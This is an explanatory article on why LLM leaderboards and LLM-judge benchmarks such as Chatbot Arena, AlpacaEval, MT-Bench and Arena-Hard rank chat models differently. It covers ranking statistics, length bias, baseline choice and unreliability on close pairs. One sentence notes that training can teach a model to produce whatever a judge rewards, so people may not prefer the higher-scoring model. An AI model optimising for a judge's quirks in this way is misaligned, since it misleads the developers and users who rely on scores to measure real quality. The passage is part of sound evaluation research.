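# Disagreement among LLM leaderboards and judge panels on model rankings

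## How chat models are ranked and how rankings are compared

On the public website Chatbot Arena, people compare two chatbots' answers without knowing which chatbot wrote which. Visitors' choices placed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 seventh out of nine models. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had two newer Anthropic models judge the same 4,000 comparisons, and Claude Opus 4 came fourth with each judge.

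Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, mostly get requests that have no answer key, such as drafting a letter, explaining an error message or planning a trip. Ranking models on such requests requires judging which answers are better. On Chatbot Arena, visitors do the judging. A cheaper option is an LLM judge, a language model that scores answers or picks the better of two. Developers rely on the resulting scores when they release a model or publish a training method, as *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) notes, and they usually treat those scores as stable.

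An evaluator is anything that ranks models, whether a pool of human voters, a benchmark together with its judge, or an index built from several benchmarks. Two evaluators can rank the same models differently by chance, because there were few votes or prompts or because a judge's verdicts are inconsistent. They can also differ because they reward different things, in which case more data will not make their rankings agree. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how each evaluator turns individual answers into a ranking.

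### Chatbot Arena and the Bradley–Terry model

On Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena), a visitor types any question and two anonymous models answer it. The visitor votes for one of them, clicks "tie" or "both are bad", or keeps chatting until one seems better. The site shows the models' names only after the vote. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024, *Chatbot Arena*) chose head-to-head votes because asking people which of two answers they prefer is much easier than getting a large crowd to use the same grading scale. The site opened in April 2023. By January 2024 it had collected about 240,000 votes on more than 50 models from about 90,000 users, with 77% of the conversations in English.

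These votes are spread very unevenly across pairs of models. In the sample of models for which Chiang and colleagues print the counts, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2.1 were compared 3,053 times, while Gemini Pro and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 were compared 30 times. The percentage of battles won would therefore overrate any model that was matched with weak opponents.

The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952, deals with this by giving every model one score, s, and tying the chance of a win to the difference between two scores:

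P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(s(B) − s(A)))

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1.1 gives the higher-scoring model a 75% chance, or odds of three to one. Because the difference in scores is the logarithm of the odds, odds multiply along a chain of models. If A has three-to-one odds against B, and B has the same odds against C, the formula gives A nine-to-one odds against C, or a 90% chance of winning, even if A and C have never been compared directly. A model can therefore be placed in the table after direct comparisons with only a few others.

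Chiang and colleagues estimate the scores by maximum likelihood, choosing the set of scores that makes the recorded votes most probable. They weight each vote by the inverse of the probability that the site would show that pair of models, so that frequently shown pairs do not dominate the fit. Only differences between scores matter, so one model's score can be set to zero.

A single score per model is a simplification because it cannot represent cycles. The printed win rates contain a small one, in which Mixtral 8x7B beats GPT-3.5 51% of the time, GPT-3.5 beats Claude 2.1 51% of the time, and Claude 2.1 beats Mixtral 52% of the time. But this cycle may well be noise, because each figure comes from between 351 and 869 battles, too few to distinguish any of the three margins from an even split.

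Earlier versions of the site reported Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. Chiang and colleagues moved to Bradley–Terry because it is better suited to statistical estimation. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, also argue against Elo ratings that update after every game, because the ranking then depends on the order in which the comparisons arrive.

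Each score comes with a confidence interval. In the method that Chiang and colleagues describe, a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own, so several models can share a rank. The rule also errs towards ranking models too high, since a model with few votes has a wide interval and fewer rivals have intervals entirely above it.

### Three benchmarks with LLM judges

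Live voting is too slow and expensive for a developer who wants to test a new version every week. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, largely the same team that built Arena, therefore proposed LLM judges as a substitute in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023).

Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, MT-Bench, has 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, coding and math. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii and then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 grades each answer from 1 to 10 without comparing it to another model's, and a model's score is the mean of its 160 grades. In the original run, GPT-4 itself scored 8.99, GPT-3.5 scored 7.94, and Vicuna-13B, an open model that the team had trained, scored 6.39. Zheng and colleagues warned that absolute grades are likely to change more than head-to-head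 verdicts if the judge changes.

AlpacaEval 2 compares each tested model's answers to 805 single-turn prompts with those of one fixed baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo is also the judge. For each prompt, it gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, times 100. The baseline scores 50 by construction.

The judge's liking for long answers turned out to be a problem. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, told GPT-4 Turbo to answer in as much detail as possible, and its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50 to 64.3. Their remedy is a regression. They fit the judge's verdicts with

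P(judge prefers the model) = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)

where the logistic function turns any number into a probability. The model term stands for how good the model is relative to the baseline, and the instruction term for how hard the particular prompt is. The length term grows with the difference in length between the two answers but flattens out, on the assumption that the thousandth extra word sways the judge less than the first. They then set the length term to zero and average over the prompts again. The result is an estimate of what the win rate would have been had both answers been equally long.

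Length control alone can reverse the order of two models, even though the answers and the verdicts on them stay the same. On the raw win rate, Mixtral 8x7B leads the June 2023 version of GPT-4 by 18.3% to 15.8%. With length control, it trails by 23.7% to 30.2%.

Arena-Hard takes its prompts from Arena. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024, *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*) started with 200,000 Arena prompts, removed duplicates, non-English prompts and longer conversations, and sorted the rest into about 4,000 topics. They then used GPT-4 Turbo to check each prompt for seven qualities, including specificity, complexity and the need for domain knowledge. They removed prompts with fewer than six of these qualities and topics that averaged below five. The final 500 prompts consist of two from each of 250 remaining topics.

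For each prompt, an LLM judge (GPT-4 Turbo by default) writes its own solution, then compares the tested model's answer with that of the baseline, the March 2023 version of GPT-4. The verdict has five grades, so a heavy defeat counts more than a narrow one. The judge compares every pair of answers twice, once in each order, which makes 1,000 verdicts per model. Li and colleagues fit a Bradley–Terry model to these verdicts and report a win rate against the baseline. They estimate its confidence interval with the bootstrap, repeatedly resampling the verdicts with replacement and measuring how much the win rate varies.

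### Prompts, judge, baseline and aggregation

| Evaluator | Prompts | Judge | Baseline model | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Whatever visitors type | Visitors, one vote per battle | None; models meet each other | Bradley–Terry scores |
| MT-Bench | 80 two-turn questions | GPT-4, grades from 1 to 10 | None | Mean of 160 grades |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 single-turn prompts | GPT-4 Turbo, probability of a win | GPT-4 Turbo | Mean win rate, raw or length-controlled |
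| Arena-Hard | 500 prompts filtered from Arena | GPT-4 Turbo, five grades, both orders | GPT-4, March 2023 version | Bradley–Terry, reported as a win rate |

When two of these evaluators disagree, the cause can be a difference in any of the last four columns, and often in several at once. For example, Arena-Hard's designers credited its carefully chosen prompts for its closer match with Arena than AlpacaEval achieves. Gao and colleagues object that Arena-Hard also uses five-grade verdicts while AlpacaEval uses two grades, so comparing the benchmarks does not isolate the effect of the prompts.

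The opening example isolates the cause of a ranking change more clearly. Han and Kim changed only the judges and kept the same prompts, answers and Bradley–Terry aggregation, so the move from seventh to fourth must come from the verdicts. The reversal of Mixtral and GPT-4 isolates the effect of aggregation just as clearly.

The choice of baseline can change which model ranks higher. Benchmarks use a baseline to save money. For 20 models and 500 prompts, comparing every pair of models in both orders takes 190,000 verdicts, while comparing each model only with a baseline takes 20,000. But the tested models are then never compared directly with each other. Suppose the baseline's answers to three prompts deserve 5 points each, model A's deserve 6, 6 and 1, and model B's deserve 9, 4 and 4. Model A beats the baseline on two prompts and model B on one, so A ranks higher. In a direct comparison,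 B would beat A on the first and third prompts. B would also rank first if the baseline's answers deserved 3 points each.

### Kendall's tau, Spearman's rho and Cohen's kappa

Researchers usually test an evaluator by comparing its ranking with a reference ranking, most often Arena's. The reference ranking may itself be inaccurate. Dubois and colleagues call Arena a silver standard and concede that its voters may judge by surface features and miss factual errors.

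Kendall's tau is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Suppose one ranking is A B C D E and the other is B A C E D. The rankings disagree on two of the ten pairs (A and B, D and E) and agree on the other eight, so tau is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Tau ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for fully reversed ones.

There is a handy way to read any value of tau. If a share r of the pairs is reversed and there are no ties, the share in agreement is 1 − r, so

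tau = (1 − r) − r = 1 − 2r, and therefore r = (1 − tau) / 2

In the example, r is (1 − 0.6) / 2 = 0.2, which matches the two reversed pairs in ten. Even at a tau of 0.8, the two rankings order one pair in ten differently. The conversion is only approximate when there are ties. Han and Kim, Ayyagari, and Gao and colleagues all use tau-b, which adjusts the denominator for tied pairs.

Spearman's rho looks at how far each model moves. With d for the difference between a model's two ranks and n for the number of models, and again without ties,

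rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

In the same example, A, B, D and E each move by one place and C stays put. The squared differences add up to 4, so rho is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. The same disagreement gives a tau of 0.6, so a tau from one study can't be compared directly with a rho from another.

Rho can also be lower than tau. Because it squares the differences in rank, one long move lowers it more than several short ones. If the second ranking were E A B C D, with the last model now first, four pairs would be reversed and tau would be 0.2. The squared differences would add up to 20, so rho would be 0.

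Both statistics treat a swap at the top of the table the same as a swap at the bottom, and both ignore how confident an evaluator was. Li and colleagues describe two benchmarks that rank the same model first, one with 60% confidence and the other with 90%, a difference that rho does not reflect. The values are also coarse when there are few models. Nine models make 36 pairs, so reversing a single pair changes tau by about 0.06.

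Cohen's kappa compares two sets of verdicts on the same items, say a judge's choices and the voters' choices over the same battles, and no ranking enters into it. If p is the share of items on which the two agree and c the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each hands out each verdict, then

kappa = (p − c) / (1 − c)

The formula gives 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Correcting for chance matters because raw agreement depends heavily on how many verdicts are possible. On first-turn MT-Bench answers, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's head-to-head verdicts matched those of human experts 85% of the time with ties left out and 66% with ties included. Two judges choosing at random would agree 50% of the time in the first case and 33% in the second, so the corrected scores are about 0.70 and 0.49.

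### Why a judge can be poor on verdicts and good on rankings

A judge with a higher kappa does not necessarily produce a ranking closer to the voters'.

Suppose people prefer model X's answer to model Y's on 60 of every 100 prompts. A first judge has the same preferences but makes random errors that reverse its verdict on 30% of prompts. X then wins 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54% of the verdicts, so it still leads, but by less. With 100 prompts, sampling error would put the models in the wrong order about one time in five. With 2,500 prompts, the standard error is one percentage point, and X's share is four standard errors above an even split. This judge agrees with people on only 70% of prompts, a kappa of 0.39, but it ranks the two models correctly if there are enough prompts.

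A second judge makes no random errors but is biased toward some feature of Y's answers, perhaps their length. It chooses Y on 15 of the 60 prompts where people chose X. It agrees with people on 85% of prompts and its kappa is 0.71, but X wins only 45% of its verdicts, so it ranks the two models in the wrong order. Adding prompts narrows the confidence interval around the wrong figure but does not correct it.

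Anyone who picked a judge by kappa would pick the second one. The first judge's errors shrink the measured lead from 10 points to 4, but about six times as many prompts would establish the order with the same confidence.

An error averages out when it is unrelated to which model wrote the answer. One example is LLM judges' preference for the first of two answers. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of nearly equivalent answers in both orders, and it chose the same answer in only 65% of cases. In most of the others it chose whichever came first. This bias is systematic, but it does little harm to the ranking when the order is randomized, as in AlpacaEval, or when each pair is judged in both orders, as in Arena-Hard, because both methods spread its effect evenly over the models. Neither method removes a preference for long answers, because answer length depends on the model.

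How often a judge's verdicts agree with people's also depends on which models are compared. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 and people agreed on about 70% of verdicts when two models were close in strength, and on nearly all of them when one was far better. Gao and colleagues evaluated judges on both single verdicts and the rankings they produced, and report that judges who were more accurate on single verdicts did not always produce rankings closer to Arena's.

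Human votes contain both kinds of error too. Han and Kim point out that each Arena battle has one vote from one person, who may prefer an answer that most readers would think worse. A judge that agrees with most readers then counts as wrong. Low kappa against these votes may therefore reflect a biased judge or just erratic voters, and one vote per battle is not enough to tell which. Voters' random errors largely cancel over all the battles between two models, which is a good reason to look at rankings as well as individual verdicts.

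Running the same judge again on the same answers, as Ayyagari did, reveals the random part of its error. Detecting a bias that repeats in every run requires a second evaluator, and even then the comparison does not show which of the two is biased.

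## Chat benchmarks checked against Chatbot Arena

Developers of most chat benchmarks compare them with Chatbot Arena and report high agreement. AlpacaEval's developers report a Spearman correlation of 0.98 with Arena's ranking. The reported Pearson correlations, which compare scores rather than ranks, are 0.91 for Arena-Hard and 0.95 for WildBench, a benchmark of 1,024 prompts from real users. Researchers rely heavily on such figures. Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) state in *The Progress Illusion* that more than 90% of recent papers on preference optimization, which trains a model on choices between answers, report results from AlpacaEval alone.

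Xu and colleagues object that developers validate these benchmarks on models of widely varying quality, then use them to compare models that are nearly equal. The models used for validation range from small, old ones to the best available, so most pairs are easy to rank, and a benchmark can reach a high correlation by getting those pairs right. But a researcher who has changed a training recipe compares two versions of one model, perhaps a point or two apart, and a high correlation over all pairs is little evidence that the benchmark can rank those two correctly.

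### Tau on close pairs

Xu and colleagues therefore compute Kendall's tau twice. The overall tau counts every pair of models. Tau on close pairs counts only pairs whose benchmark scores differ by less than the gain a typical recent paper reports. They set this margin at 2 points for most benchmarks and half a point for MT-Bench, which grades answers on a ten-point scale.

The method comes from research on automatic summaries. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) applied it to ROUGE, which scores a machine-written summary by the words and phrases it shares with a human-written one. The recent papers surveyed in the study reported an average gain of 0.5 ROUGE points. On two collections of summaries with human ratings, ROUGE's overall tau was 0.45 and 0.73. On pairs of systems within 0.5 points of each other, it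 was 0.08 and 0, so ROUGE ordered those pairs about as well as chance.

Xu and colleagues checked eight evaluators of chat models against Arena's May 2024 leaderboard. Two of them, MixEval and its harder subset, use questions with known answers, chosen from existing benchmarks to resemble real users' queries. The last column below converts tau into the approximate share of close pairs that the evaluator and Arena order differently.

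| Evaluator | Tau, all pairs | Margin in points | Tau, close pairs | Close pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 0.869 | 2 | 0.196 | 40% |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 0.815 | 2 | 0.319 | 34% |
| AlpacaEval 1 | 0.583 | 2 | −0.140 | 57% |
| Arena-Hard | 0.773 | 2 | 0.207 | 40% |
| MT-Bench | 0.788 | 0.5 | 0.349 | 33% |
| MixEval | 0.808 | 2 | 0.384 | 31% |
| MixEval-Hard | 0.867 | 2 | 0.076 | 46% |
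| WildBench | 0.824 | 2 | too few pairs | – |

Every evaluator with a result for close pairs of models agrees with Arena much less often on those pairs than on all pairs. Length-controlled AlpacaEval orders about 93% of all pairs the same way Arena does, but only about 60% of pairs within 2 points.

Xu and colleagues write that every overall tau exceeds 0.7, although their table gives 0.583 for AlpacaEval 1. They date the leaderboard to 15 May 2024 but list a version of GPT-4o mini from July 2024, so at least some scores must be later. Developers have long since replaced these models, so the numbers are much more useful for understanding how people validate benchmarks than for judging any benchmark's current standing.

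Some of the values also rest on very few pairs. Xu and colleagues left out WildBench's value because fewer than 15 pairs fell within the margin, but they do not report the counts for the other evaluators. At a margin of 0.3 points, MixEval-Hard has a tau of −1, meaning it reversed every pair, which could easily happen by chance if there were only three or four pairs.

### Why the correlation falls when models are close

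Selecting only pairs with a small measured difference lowers tau for any evaluator with noisy scores, even one whose preferences match the voters' exactly, so a low tau on these pairs does not show that a benchmark is biased.

Suppose AlpacaEval's only fault were that it has 805 prompts instead of infinitely many. A win rate of 20% then has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and the difference between two such win rates has one of about 2 points. Suppose also that before the test any true difference was about as likely as any other. If one model leads by m points and the standard error of the difference is s, the leader is truly better with probability Φ(m/s), where Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given value. The expected tau among pairs with that lead is

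tau = 2Φ(m/s) − 1

A model that leads by 1 point, or half a standard error, is truly better 69% of the time. With a 2-point lead, this rises to 84%. The average for leads spread evenly between 0 and 2 points is 68%, which gives a tau of 0.37. If true win rates were spread evenly over 50 points, the same benchmark would reverse only about 3 pairs in 100, for an overall tau of 0.94.

The same calculation applies to wider margins and to Arena-Hard, whose 500 prompts give a standard error of about 3 points for a score difference. The table lists these rough values alongside those Xu and colleagues report.

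| Pairs counted | AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled), noise alone | Reported | Arena-Hard, noise alone | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 2 points | 0.37 | 0.196 | 0.26 | 0.207 |
| Within 5 points | 0.68 | 0.517 | 0.55 | 0.325 |
| Within 10 points | 0.84 | 0.730 | 0.76 | 0.470 |
| All pairs | 0.94 | 0.869 | 0.91 | 0.773 |

At 2 points, noise alone accounts for most of the fall, and for nearly all of it on Arena-Hard, since an unbiased benchmark of that size would reach only about 0.26. The most striking numbers in *The Progress Illusion* are therefore its weakest evidence on whether LLM judges and voters have different preferences.

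Wider margins are more informative. Among pairs up to 10 points apart, prompt noise alone would lower Arena-Hard's tau to about 0.76, but the reported value is 0.47. The true gap is probably larger, because all models answer the same prompts and part of their sampling error cancels when their scores are compared. Adding more prompts of the same kind would not close this gap. It could come from Arena-Hard's deliberately difficult prompts, its judge or its baseline, and some of it could come from Chatbot Arena.

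Arena's order of close models is also uncertain. If Arena has a share q of the pairs in the wrong order, and its errors are independent of the benchmark's, the observed tau is the true tau multiplied by 1 − 2q. If Arena had one in five of AlpacaEval's close pairs in the wrong order, the tau of 0.37 expected from noise would fall to 0.22, close to the reported 0.196. This is only an illustration, since nobody has measured q for these pairs, but at that error rate little bias would be needed to explain the result.

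Xu and colleagues report both the raw AlpacaEval win rate and the Arena score for a subset of 20 models. The two evaluators rank 180 of the 190 model pairs in the same order (tau = 0.89), but they disagree on 5 of the 15 pairs that are within 2 points of each other on AlpacaEval (tau = 0.33).

In all five of those reversals, the Arena scores are between 4 and 11 points apart. Arena uses a chess-style scale, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds, so an 11-point lead means that voters prefer the higher-ranked model about 51.6% of the time. Ruling out an even split at 95% confidence would take nearly 4,000 votes between two models 11 points apart. In eight of the other close pairs, the Arena scores are 13 to 76 points apart, and AlpacaEval's order matches Arena's in all eight. At least in this subset, AlpacaEval misorders close pairs only when voters barely distinguish the models.

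The more worrying disagreement in the same list is over Yi-34B-Chat and the March 2023 version of GPT-4. Yi-34B-Chat leads on raw win rate, 29.7% to 22.1%, but is 75 points behind on Arena, which means that voters would prefer GPT-4 about 61% of the time. The pair is not close on either measure, so noise is a poor explanation. Long answers may be the reason, since these win rates are not controlled for length. Tau on close pairs leaves such cases out, although they are the best evidence of a lasting difference between two evaluators.

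Gao and colleagues ran a similar test that deals with part of the problem. They selected close pairs by the gap in Arena ratings and dropped those with overlapping 95% confidence intervals, so the human order of the remaining pairs was fairly well established. With 18 models and Arena data from July 2024, agreement still fell sharply for close pairs under almost every combination of prompts and judge. With AlpacaEval's prompts and GPT-4o as the judge, for example, tau was about 0.25 lower for pairs roughly 40 Arena points apart.

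A gap of 40 points means that voters prefer the higher-rated model about 56% of the time. If GPT-4o's judgments matched the voters' preferences and it compared two such models directly on 805 prompts, sampling error would put them in the wrong order less than once in a thousand times. This suggests that GPT-4o's judgments do differ from the voters' preferences for at least some pairs, though noise could explain more of the disagreement when gaps are smaller or scoring is less direct. Like the other tests, this one has a small sample. Its 18 models make only 153 pairs, and the narrowest band that Gao and colleagues plot contains about eight of them.

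### The effect of the baseline model

Part of the disagreement between chat benchmarks and Arena may come from the fixed baseline in AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard rather than from their LLM judges. To isolate the baseline's effect, Xu and colleagues used only human votes and ranked models as AlpacaEval does, by comparing each one with a fixed baseline.

The study used 55,000 published Arena votes on 64 models and made each of the ten most frequent models the baseline in turn. For each baseline, it ranked the other models by their win rate against that model, then compared this ranking with Arena's official Bradley–Terry ranking. Although both rankings were based on human votes, the highest tau was only 0.583, with Claude Instant 1 as the baseline. The lowest was 0.399, with GPT-4 Turbo, AlpacaEval 2's own baseline.

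These figures probably overstate the harm of using a fixed baseline, because keeping only the baseline's battles discards most of the data. Each of the ten baselines took part in 3,448 to 7,387 battles, which would be 55 to 117 votes per opponent if spread evenly over 63 opponents. A win rate from 100 votes has a standard error of up to 5 points. The battles are spread unevenly, so some win rates are based on far fewer votes. A Bradley–Terry ranking from an equally small random sample of battles would show how much of the drop is due to having less data, but Xu and colleagues report no such control.

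The number of votes does not explain the differences among baselines. GPT-4 Turbo had the most battles but the lowest tau. It separated the models in the top quarter of the ranking better than any other baseline, but separated the rest poorly.

Prompts on which models A and B get the same verdict against the baseline don't help rank them. If the baseline beats both models on every prompt, both have a win rate of zero, and their win rates don't show which is better. The same happens if both models beat a very weak baseline on every prompt.

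The Bradley–Terry model gives the size of the effect for less extreme cases. Let p be the chance that a tested model beats the baseline, and let A's score be higher than B's by a small amount d. A's win rate is then higher by about p(1 − p)d. This signal shrinks quickly as p approaches 0 or 1. The sampling error shrinks too, but only with the square root of p(1 − p). To separate A and B by z standard errors takes about

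n = 2z² / (d² p(1 − p))

prompts, if the errors in the two win rates are independent.

If one model would win 55% of direct comparisons with another, separating them by 1.96 standard errors takes about 380 prompts when they are compared directly. It takes about 760 when each is compared with a baseline of equal strength instead, about 2,100 if the baseline wins or loses 90% of the time, and about 9,700 if it wins or loses 98% of the time. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, which is barely enough with a well-matched baseline and too few with a badly matched one.

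*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai et al., 2026) measured this loss on newer models and a newer benchmark, the 750-prompt Arena-Hard v2.0. Five LLM judges compared every pair among 22 models, for a total of about 866,000 comparisons. This made it possible to use each model in turn as the baseline and also to rank the models without one.

OpenAI's o3 was the strongest of the 22 models. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, it beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts could not be used to rank its opponents. When o3 was the baseline, only 45% of prompts produced different verdicts for the two models in a pair, averaged over all pairs. The share was highest, at 61%, when o3 Mini was the baseline.

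Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that a benchmark needs 617 prompts on which the two verdicts differ to detect a 55–45 edge four times out of five. That means about 1,010 prompts in total with the best baseline and 1,370 with o3, both more than Arena-Hard v2.0 has. It can detect a 60–40 edge, which takes about 250 to 340 prompts. A weighted test that also uses the size of each win lowers the requirement for the 55–45 edge to 930 prompts with an average baseline, which is still more than the benchmark has.

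The choice of baseline also affected agreement with people. The ranking with o3 as baseline had a tau of 0.324 against Arena scores from September 2025, and the one with Qwen3 32B had 0.581. Across the five judges, the gap between a good and a bad baseline was at least as large as the gap between the best and the worst judge. Models in the middle of the tested group generally made the best baselines, which fits the formula. A benchmark for the strongest models therefore needs a strong baseline, and a new one when those models improve.

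Even without a baseline, the rankings built from all pairs had an overall tau of only 0.33 to 0.51 with Arena, depending on the judge, which is well below the 2024 values. The 22 models were all fairly recent, so more of the pairs were probably close and hard to rank, which may explain the drop. LLM judges may also agree less with Arena's voters than they did in 2024. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used open-weight judges, while the benchmark's developers used proprietary ones, which makes a direct comparison with the older values even harder. Whatever the cause, a benchmark's overall tau of 0.77 or 0.87 from 2024 can't be assumed to hold for the next generation of models.

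Gao and colleagues also found that, with most strong judges, stronger baselines gave rankings further from Arena's. But when Xu and colleagues reran AlpacaEval on 46 models with 20 baselines, the choice of baseline made little difference. Overall tau averaged 0.705 with baselines from the weakest quarter and between 0.742 and 0.752 with the others. On pairs within 2 points, tau stayed between −0.01 and 0.14 for every quarter. A better single baseline might help overall, but it did not make AlpacaEval reliable on close pairs.

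Using several baselines at once is probably less promising than it looks. WildBench averages each model's results against three baselines of different strength. On pairs of models within 2 points of each other, this average has a tau of 0.455 with Arena, compared with −0.333, 0 and −0.429 for the individual baselines. Xu and colleagues conclude that aggregation makes up for the weaknesses of individual baselines. But in the scores they print, only 11 pairs are that close on the average. Eight are in the same order as on Arena and three are reversed, so tau would change by 0.18 if one pair switched order.

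Using three baselines also requires three times as many verdicts. Xu and colleagues tested whether the benefit remains without the extra verdicts by giving AlpacaEval a randomly chosen baseline for each prompt, which kept the number of verdicts the same. Tau on pairs within 2 points was between 0.04 and 0.08, no better than with one baseline for all prompts. If the gain on WildBench is real, it may come from the extra verdicts.

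### The value of a one- or two-point lead

A gain of less than 2 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval is weak evidence of improvement. In the data from *The Progress Illusion*, two models with scores this close were in the same order on Arena about 60% of the time. The other 40% could reflect noise or a difference in taste, but the distinction hardly matters to someone deciding whether to adopt a new training method.

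Using more prompts reduces noise, and so does comparing the new model directly with the old one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend direct comparison whenever a new method has an obvious predecessor, since a third model is then unnecessary. Neither measure corrects a judge's bias toward qualities that people don't prefer.

The 60% is also an average over all leads from zero to 2 points, so a lead of 1.9 deserves more trust than 60% and a lead of 0.2 deserves less. It comes from leaderboard models that mostly have different developers, whereas Xu and colleagues are worried about comparisons between two versions of the same model. For these, the figure could be too high or too low. Two versions often give similar answers to the same prompt, so more of the sampling error cancels and a small lead is more reliable. But a training method can also teach a model to produce whatever the judge rewards,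 and then people may not prefer the higher-scoring version even when its lead is large. Xu and colleagues did not test such pairs separately.

Small gains still have some value. Deutsch and colleagues compare progress on such metrics to stochastic gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, in which many steps go the wrong way but the average step goes the right way. Their overall correlations were positive, so they expect consistent gains in score over several years to bring better systems. This works if the errors in different papers are unrelated. But if every paper uses the same judge, and that judge is biased toward long answers, the errors go in the same direction and accumulate along with the progress.

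Deutsch and colleagues also acknowledge that their own close-pair figures are based on few systems, and perhaps on too few human ratings to order similar ones. They suggest that people judge close systems head to head in future, instead of spreading their effort over systems of very different quality. For chat models, that would mean collecting many more votes on the pairs that a leaderboard does not reliably separate.

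A fixed margin of 2 points is a crude test. Whether a lead of that size is distinguishable from noise depends on the number of prompts, the baseline and how often the two models' verdicts differ, all of which vary from pair to pair. Resampling the prompts, as Ayyagari does, tests each pair separately.

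## How the choice of reference, models and statistic changes reported agreement

Reported agreement between benchmarks depends on which one serves as the reference, which models are compared and which statistic is used. *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) varied these choices using data on more than 50 benchmarks and 200 models, and showed that each could decide whether two benchmarks appeared to agree. Researchers often make these choices without giving a reason.

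### The reference benchmark

Perlitz and colleagues calculated Kendall's tau for pairs of benchmarks, using 20 randomly chosen models for each pair. The table compares three chat evaluators with each other and with four sets of questions that have known answers.

| Reference | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench | Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 0.82 | 0.87 | – |
| MT-Bench | 0.57 | – | 0.87 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | – | 0.57 | 0.82 |
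| MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| AGIEval (exams written for people) | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard (average of several tests) | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.36 |

AlpacaEval's tau is 0.82 when the reference is Arena and 0.57 when it is MT-Bench. Both references seem reasonable, since all three evaluators are meant to measure the quality of a chatbot's answers.

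Some of this gap must come from the choice of models, however. If AlpacaEval and MT-Bench order two models differently, one of them must also differ from Arena on that pair. AlpacaEval and Arena differ on 9% of pairs (tau 0.82), and MT-Bench and Arena on 6.5% (tau 0.87). If all three comparisons used the same models and had no ties, AlpacaEval and MT-Bench could differ on at most 15.5% of pairs, for a tau of at least 0.69. The reported value is lower, so the three figures almost certainly come from different sets of models.

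AlpacaEval has a higher tau with MMLU than with MT-Bench, although MMLU contains no open-ended requests. Perlitz and colleagues warn that a high correlation does not show that two benchmarks measure the same thing, because strong models tend to do well at most tasks.

Benchmarks with known answers also disagree with each other, so LLM judges and voters can't be the only cause of conflicting rankings. *Benchmark²* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ranked 11 models on 15 such benchmarks, five each in mathematics, general reasoning, and knowledge and understanding. It then averaged each benchmark's tau with the other four in its group. The averages ran from 0.52 for AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, to 0.79 for the science questions in ARC and the graduate-level questions in SuperGPQA. Eleven models make 55 pairs, so a benchmark with an average of 0.79 ordered about 6 pairs differently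 from a typical benchmark in its group, and AIME ordered about 13 differently. The models ranged from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, so many of the pairs should have been easy to order.

AIME's low figure may be mostly noise. The 2024 competition had only 30 problems, so a model that solves 30% of them has a standard error of about 8 points. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, has an average tau of 0.65, which is more likely due to the benchmarks it was compared with. These include two tests of following instructions and one of emotional intelligence, and comparing it only with knowledge tests might have given a higher figure.

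### The number and range of models

With few models, two benchmarks can agree by chance. Five models can be ranked in 120 ways, and 14 of those rankings have a tau of at least 0.6 with any given ranking. Two unrelated benchmarks would therefore reach 0.6 about 12% of the time. With ten models, the chance is below 1%.

Perlitz and colleagues found that tau varied with a standard deviation of up to about 0.25 when they drew different small sets of models. Tau between Arena and MT-Bench ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99.

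*RehearsalBench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict the effects of changes at a company, is a good example of how to report uncertainty about agreement between rankings. Its ranking of 12 models correlated at 0.92 with their ranking on 33 real changes, but the 95% confidence interval extended down to 0.50. The correlation depended much more on the choice of test cases than on any one model. Leaving out a US bank, one of the four data sources, lowered it to 0.73, while leaving out any single model never lowered it below 0.90.

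Agreement also depends on how close the models are in the ranking. Perlitz and colleagues found that average tau was lower for models next to each other in the ranking than for the same number of models drawn at random, which is the same effect as the low tau on close pairs. Tau was lowest in the middle of the ranking, at below 0.2, compared with just under 0.5 among the weakest models and around 0.3 among the strongest.

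A benchmark may also be too noisy to reproduce even its own ranking, as Perlitz and colleagues point out. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for machine learning on tables that contain text, includes an analysis of how much disagreement such noise causes. It considers two independent benchmarks of the same kind and size, which can differ only through noise. If N is the number of test items, Δ the true difference between two models and σ the noise per item, and if the noise follows a bell curve, each benchmark orders the two models correctly with probability Φ(√N·Δ/σ). The expected tau is then the average over all pairs of

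(2Φ(√N·Δ/σ) − 1)²

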